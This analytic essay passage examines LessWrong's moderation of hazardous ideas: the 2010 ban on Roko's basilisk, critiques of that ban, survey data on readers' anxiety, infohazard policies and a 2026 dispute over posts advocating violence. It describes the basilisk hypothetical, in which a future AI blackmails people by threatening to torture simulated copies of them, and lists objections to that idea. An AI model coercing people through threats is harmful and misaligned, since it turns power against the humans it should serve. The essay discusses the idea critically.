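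Some of the restraint has come from writers rather than moderators. On 29 July 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published its internal infohazard policy on LessWrong, seven months after a post there by Jessica Taylor, a critic of such secrecy. An internal policy applies before anything is posted, so moderators have nothing to delete and readers see no notice or gap in a thread that would make them curious. However, outsiders also never hear about the decision to withhold something, so they cannot object to it.

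LessWrong does not promote a similar standard for everyone who writes about AI, probably in part because a forum's users can publish elsewhere, whereas a company can hold its staff to a policy. The site would also need to say which AI research is too dangerous to post, and it has no agreed list like the one Pace took from biology. *Information Hazards* calls such policies "tricky" and warns that excessive control has its own dangers.

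The EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, goes a little further. Under its guidelines, it discourages and may delete "information hazards that concern us", though moderators must judge what qualifies. On LessWrong, authors have had to judge for themselves. In July 2024, a user was still asking whether people should censor themselves when discussing existential risk from AI, according to LessWrong's list of posts on the subject.

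### Violence again in 2026

The question of violence came up again on 25 May 2026, when Mikhail Samin published a post asking LessWrong to prohibit specific calls for it. By then concern about AI had spread well beyond the forum, and someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Samin feared that after another such attack, the press would blame everyone worried about the dangers of AI.

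Oliver Habryka, who leads moderation on the site, had taken almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's 2012 position. He allowed people to advocate violence in general terms against large groups, because he wanted them to do it in the open, where others could tell them why they were wrong. If moderators banned the subject, people might conclude that the community secretly agreed with them. jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, similarly compared deleting such comments to destroying police body camera footage, since both remove evidence of what someone did. Another user objected that a site can stop publishing a comment without destroying it.

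If someone announced a plan to firebomb a company's office the next day and invited others along, Habryka would still very likely delete the comment and report its author to the police. He had already stopped one user from sending private messages. He found the American legal test for incitement a helpful guide. Under that test, speech counts as incitement if the speaker is calling for imminent violence and is likely to bring it about. He expected to settle other cases as they came up, and thought that volunteers discussing how to join the war in Ukraine would probably be fine.

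Samin worried less about persuasion than about violent people using the site to find each other. He also saw a weakness in the case for open argument, because LessWrong's software limits how often heavily downvoted users can post. Someone who defends violence may therefore be unable to continue the conversation that is supposed to change his mind. Readers cannot tell whether others share his view but stay silent. Samin suggested removing comments defending violence from public threads and keeping them in a log that law enforcement could read.

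His post had a score of −5, and most of the replies favored Habryka's approach. One user warned, "We know what happened the last time someone deleted a comment on LessWrong." Yudkowsky and Habryka both wanted less violence and a better reputation for the site, but they disagreed about whether deletion would achieve this, and neither had measured its effect. Samin's point about people finding each other is harder to answer with public argument, because two people who want to plan an attack only need to exchange addresses.

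### The rules that stand now

LessWrong's FAQ, as of September 2026, says that the team has no up-to-date document covering moderation of the whole site and works mostly by "case-law", deciding each case and writing up the reasons. Habryka's position has replaced the 2012 proposal on violence, and the FAQ does not mention the deletion policy. The main rules affecting hazardous material follow.

| Material | Who decides | What happens to it |
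|---|---|---|
| A post the team decides it cannot display | The LessWrong team | Probably goes back to the author's drafts |
| A comment under someone's post | Moderators, or the post's author if he or she has enough karma | Disappears from the thread, and the commenter receives a copy |
| A heated or divisive discussion | Moderators | Stays readable, but they may lock it, move it or hide it from the homepage |
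| A post or comment from a new user | Moderators | May go to a section for rejected content |
| An attempt to organize violence | Moderators, case by case | Likely deletion, and perhaps a report to the police |

Authors need more than 50 karma to moderate comments on their personal blog posts, and more than 2,000 to do so on posts that the team has promoted to the front page. Authors who qualify can also ban people from commenting on their posts, so the people being criticized now hold much of the power to remove criticism. Anyone with a complaint about the team can message a user called Vaniver, and the FAQ describes no further appeal.

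## Whether the rules keep ideas from being criticised

A rule against spreading a dangerous idea can also remove arguments against that idea and stop people from correcting a moderator's mistake. Critics have accused LessWrong of both. They have also claimed that the ban revealed what the site's users believed, and that the reasoning behind it would excuse almost any censorship. Some of these complaints are stronger than others.

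### The lost refutations

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* argues that deleting discussions full of counterarguments left readers who were already frightened with "greatly reduced access to arguments refuting the notion".

The article's own advice to such readers gives an idea of what they were missing. It starts from the number of things that must all be true for the threat to work. A person must be able to model a superintelligence, this particular AI must come to exist, it must be able to rebuild a close copy of that person, and it must have no better use for its resources than torture. The person must also regard the copy's pain as their own. Suppose there are ten such conditions and, generously, that each has an even chance of holding if the earlier ones do:

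(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024

If ten conditions each have a one in ten chance of being met, the chance that all ten are met is one in ten billion. The editors add that extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, so finding a story gripping is no evidence that it is true.

Other objections to the basilisk don't depend on arithmetic. One is that nobody has to follow a decision theory that gives terrible results. Another is that the AI could not be sure that it was not itself in a simulation, run by something stronger to see whether it would torture people. Charles Stross pointed out that if an AI develops by improving itself from a simple "seed", people alive today are only remotely involved in its creation. He compared blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother.

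Yudkowsky explained in the 2014 Reddit discussion why he withheld such replies. He thought that people with expert knowledge of hazardous ideas should "just never discuss them at all", even to explain why a particular version fails, because the explanation identifies the obstacle and somebody cleverer may see a way around it. He broke this rule in the same comment by describing one obstacle, "with some reluctance", and said he was withholding others.

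Withholding criticism is sensible for some ideas. If an engineer publishes the exact reason a bomb design fails, the next builder learns what to fix. In October 2015 a LessWrong user defended Yudkowsky by arguing that, in programming, code isn't safe just because someone sees no way for it to fail. Another user answered that this is why careful programmers show their code to many experts, and that secret code is more likely to keep its flaws. The first user replied that someone who doesn't need the code can choose not to run it, and on this view public discussion is like running untested code on a critical system.

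That reply works only if the idea is useless. The second user thought discussing it could improve people's understanding of decision theory, a normal purpose for a LessWrong thread.

The larger problem with Yudkowsky's rule is that it prevents the public from correcting a mistaken judgment. Suppose a moderator wrongly decides that an idea is hazardous. The best evidence of the mistake is a good refutation, but anyone who has one must keep quiet about it. If everyone follows the rule, outsiders hear the same silence whether the idea is dangerous or harmless:

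P(silence | dangerous) / P(silence | harmless) = 1/1 = 1

A reader who put the chance of danger at 1% before the silence should still put it at 1% afterwards. Specialists could correct the moderator in private only if he consulted them, and he could not then tell the public why he had changed his mind.

In December 2010, the ban's defenders had trouble justifying it because they could not fully explain their reasons. One wrote that he and others who agreed with Yudkowsky "cannot speak freely about our reasoning", and asked doubters to accept that they had good reasons. A user who also thought the idea dangerous observed that, without the details, this could persuade people only through authority. This user expected the danger to disappear over the following decades as decision theory improved, but the ban made some of that work harder to do on LessWrong.

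Users then argued over how much weight to give authority. One of them, shokwave, thought that a perfectly rational observer who trusted Yudkowsky's judgment would become more confident that the idea was dangerous, enough to approve of the censorship. Another user replied that if a neighbor, Tim, announced that aliens were out to get him, this should mainly reduce one's trust in Tim.

The example started with a probability of one in ten billion that Tim's aliens existed. Suppose he would certainly mention them if they did, and that one person in a million would make the same announcement falsely. The probability that he is right is then about

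10<sup>-10</sup> / 10<sup>-6</sup> = 10<sup>-4</sup>

Tim's announcement makes his claim about aliens a million times more likely to be true, but it is still almost certainly false. Yudkowsky's alarm was also some evidence of danger, and he was a far better judge of AI than Tim is of aliens. The strength of that evidence depended on how often someone in his position raises a false alarm, and readers could hardly estimate that without seeing his reasons.

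RationalWiki is right that the ban kept useful arguments from the people it was supposed to protect. According to its article, Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake". Rob Bensinger, who announced the end of the ban in 2015, thought it had been a bad strategy even if someone might repair Roko's argument, because Yudkowsky had drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If nobody could repair it, Bensinger thought, keeping the ban was a poor way to teach people how to handle real hazards.

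### What LessWrong users believed

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it for everyone's sanity, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* in 2014 that at least some members accepted all the premises, which made the basilisk "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them. He also reported a friend's remark that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism".

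Bensinger replied in October 2015 that anyone with a few karma points could post on LessWrong, so a post's appearance there did not mean other users endorsed it. Commenters had promptly rejected Roko's main points. Auerbach had described users as "freaked out" without asking how many, if any, believed the argument. As far as Bensinger could tell, the main evidence that users believed it was the ban, which was Yudkowsky's decision, not theirs.

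Bensinger also explained how a related mistake had spread. Roko had argued against building an AI guided by CEV, but reporters took his argument as a reason to donate. The website Outer Places claimed that Roko had told everyone to appease an all-powerful AI. Bensinger thought that sites had picked up the claim from RationalWiki and from each other. He noted that nobody had cited an example of anyone using the argument to raise money.

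His reply refutes the claim that LessWrong as a whole believed in the basilisk, but leaves open whether some people took it seriously. One commenter replied to him that many users, including Yudkowsky, had found something like Roko's argument plausible, even if they rejected the exact version. *Roko's basilisk* reports that some of the original commenters complained that reading the post had made their own punishment more likely. It also cites Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of MIRI, who wrote in 2013, after leaving, that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". Roko put the chance of harm from such ideas at about 1 in 500.

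A LessWrong commenter guessed that fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, and that a larger but still not large group avoided it in case Yudkowsky was right. The commenter thought the site's users were unusual mainly in how far they would go to accommodate people who worried. If so, many people who thought the argument was wrong could still have supported the ban.

The 2016 survey of LessWrong's past and present users is the closest thing to a measurement. It had 3,083 respondents, and the counts in *Roko's basilisk* show that 1,606 of them answered the question about the basilisk.

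| Ever felt any anxiety about it? | People | Share of answers | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 142 | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 189 | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| No | 1,275 | 79.4% | 41.4% |
| No answer | 1,477 | – | 47.9% |

The missing answers alone mean that the share answering a plain yes could be anywhere from 4.6%, if none of the people who skipped the question had felt anxious, to 52.5%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, since many probably skipped it because they had never heard of the basilisk or were tired of a long survey.

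Self-selection adds uncertainty that no such calculation can bound. People who left the community in distress may have avoided a survey about it, while others may have taken part because they had strong feelings. The survey therefore cannot give the proportion of LessWrong users who were ever anxious. At least 142 people reported anxiety, so it was not limited to the one person at SIAI whose nightmares Roko had mentioned. But four out of five respondents had never been worried, which does not support Auerbach's picture of a frightened community.

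RationalWiki's editors acknowledge the self-selection but still say the result shows "non-negligible ongoing concern" six years later. The question was whether people had *ever* felt anxious, so someone who had one bad evening in 2010 would count the same as someone still losing sleep in 2016. Anxiety also doesn't imply belief, since the editors describe readers who were severely distressed by an idea they knew was silly.

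One survey respondent, quoted in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, called the basilisk "silly and mildly off-putting". Another complained that the fixation on how ridiculous it was had stopped most people, on LessWrong and elsewhere, from thinking about more plausible ideas involving acausal trade. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that mockery, as well as deletion, may have discouraged discussion. The ban contributed to outsiders' mockery.

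### Whether a tiny risk can excuse any censorship

In July 2010 one user defended the deletion by arguing that publishing a post was almost certainly not worth it even if it raised the chance of an AI disaster by only a trillionth of a percent. The angriest critic in the thread listed other acts that people could excuse with this reasoning, from punching a man who was about to say something stupid to exterminating people. He asked why anyone who accepted it would not bomb Google if they thought the company was about to release a dangerous AI.

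The defender's figure can support almost any conclusion. A trillionth of a percent is 10<sup>-14</sup>. Counting only the roughly 6.79 billion people alive at the time, it comes to

6.79 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>-14</sup> ≈ 0.00007 expected deaths

which would hardly justify the trouble of deleting a post. With Roko's figure of 10<sup>50</sup> future lives, it comes to 10<sup>36</sup> deaths, which would justify nearly anything. The post is equally dangerous in both calculations. Another user added that nobody could tell whether the effect of a post on the risk was positive or negative.

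In December a LessWrong user defended the ban without relying on tiny probabilities. He argued that people dislike censorship because of two kinds of it. In one, those in power hide information that would lose them support, such as evidence of bribery. In the other, they suppress instructions for something they do not want done, such as breaking the copy protection on a film. He thought these made up 99.99% of what people call censorship, and he opposed both with few exceptions. Removing Roko's post seemed to him to be neither kind, so he thought the usual objections did not automatically apply.

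For such cases, he proposed letting moderators remove anything that was untrue or that an informed reader would not want to see.

| | An informed reader would want it | An informed reader would not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Keep | May remove |
| **False** | May remove | May remove |

If Roko's post was false, it did not deserve protection, and if it was true, no informed person would want to read it.

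The weakest part of the table is the bottom left, which, as one user pointed out, contains most fiction. The defender admitted that he had left out the condition that moderators would also need some positive reason to remove the material. Another user asked whether moderators should delete posts about Pascal's wager in case somebody believed it. A third thought that false claims often belong on LessWrong because it is useful to work out why they are wrong and how someone might come to believe them.

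The third user also noticed that the ban covered not only the post but also conversations about why it was false. The arguments in those conversations might be true, and an informed reader might want to see them, particularly a frightened one. By the defender's own tests, moderators should have kept them. His argument could therefore justify deleting Roko's post, at least once he had supplied the missing reason, but not the rest of the ban.

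It is also doubtful that the post fell outside the defender's first kind of censorship, because Roko was criticizing CEV, Yudkowsky's own proposal. Deleting criticism of one's own organization's plan is close to the case the defender wanted to rule out, whatever the moderator's motives. One reply similarly argued that the usual concern about transparency did apply to SIAI.

Some users defended the ban on simpler grounds. One thought it was justified simply because the post had "actually hurt actual people", though he would have left the post elsewhere on the internet, perhaps with a warning label. But he also thought that people who try to reason well need to be able to cope with such ideas, so the subject was both legitimate and inappropriate for LessWrong. A lawyer pointed out that government censorship is the most serious kind. LessWrong could not stop Roko from publishing elsewhere, which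 limited the damage to free speech but did little to help readers looking for answers on the site.

Carl Shulman, the SIAI researcher, was willing to put money on whether the censorship would spread. In December 2010 he offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next 20 months, provided they could agree on exceptions for things like spam, threats and illegal activity. To break even he would have needed to be right with probability

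500 / (500 + 50) ≈ 91%

Another user later wrote, "I should have taken this bet", but did not name a banned topic. Yudkowsky proposed his rule on violence at the end of 2012, about four months after the 20 months ended, and Shulman's exceptions would probably have covered it anyway.

The critics were right that Yudkowsky's reasoning set no limit on what LessWrong's moderators could ban, but they did not use it to ban one topic after another. By 2020, Ben Pace was refusing to remove criticism of the CDC even though he could describe how that criticism might kill people.

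### Whose interests secrecy serves

Jessica Taylor, who had previously described secrecy around MIRI, made a different complaint in a LessWrong essay on 2 December 2021. She argued that "infohazard" is a "predominantly conflict-theoretic concept". Conflict theory, as LessWrong users use the term, explains disagreements by people's opposing interests, whereas mistake theory explains them by error. If Taylor is right, someone who calls information hazardous is usually taking a side, even if the warning sounds like neutral safety advice.

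Decision theory gives this some support. Suppose a woman can take $5 or a bet that pays $12 or nothing with equal probability. The bet is worth $6 on average, so she takes it. If she can find out the result in advance for free, she will bet when she is going to win and take the $5 when she is not:

(12 + 5) / 2 = $8.50

Free and accurate information cannot lower the expected winnings of someone who uses it properly, because she could always ignore it. True information can do harm only when something else is involved, often another person or agent with different aims, such as a terrorist who wants a design for a pathogen. Acausal blackmail also requires an opponent, the blackmailing AI.

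The readers whom Roko's post upset do not fit this pattern. The thought itself was painful to them, without any enemy exploiting what they knew. Their distress is also the part of Yudkowsky's case with the best evidence. Taylor allows for such exceptions by writing "predominantly", but her description fits pathogen designs much better than ideas that cause nightmares.

A hazard can involve a conflict and still be worth keeping secret, since almost everyone is on the same side against anyone who wants to start a pandemic. Her argument is stronger when the people who decide what is hazardous also have something to lose from publication. In December 2010, Roko hinted at how much secrecy there already was around SIAI. He wrote that besides the censored post, there were things he had never posted and others that nobody had trusted him with. The people who knew these things had judged that releasing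 them would do harm, and he agreed, but outsiders had no way to check that judgment.

In July 2022 Yudkowsky asked people not to use "infohazard" for "collectively destructive info", according to LessWrong's list of posts on the subject. He did not direct this at Taylor, but it separates two cases that her complaint treats as one. A moderator who hides information that would harm the reader may be doing what the reader would want, as the defender of December 2010 claimed. If the information would harm everyone else, the reader may still want it, and the moderator is overruling him for other people's sake. Either decision can be right, but using one word for both makes it easy to present the second as a kindness to the reader.

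Yudkowsky said he deleted the post in 2010 to protect readers, and there is little evidence that he was protecting himself. He left up the threads attacking him, and Shulman noted that Yudkowsky had been prepared to accept bad publicity for SIAI. But he would have deleted the same post and refutations if he had been hiding a flaw in his own plan, and readers in 2010 had no good way to tell which he was doing.
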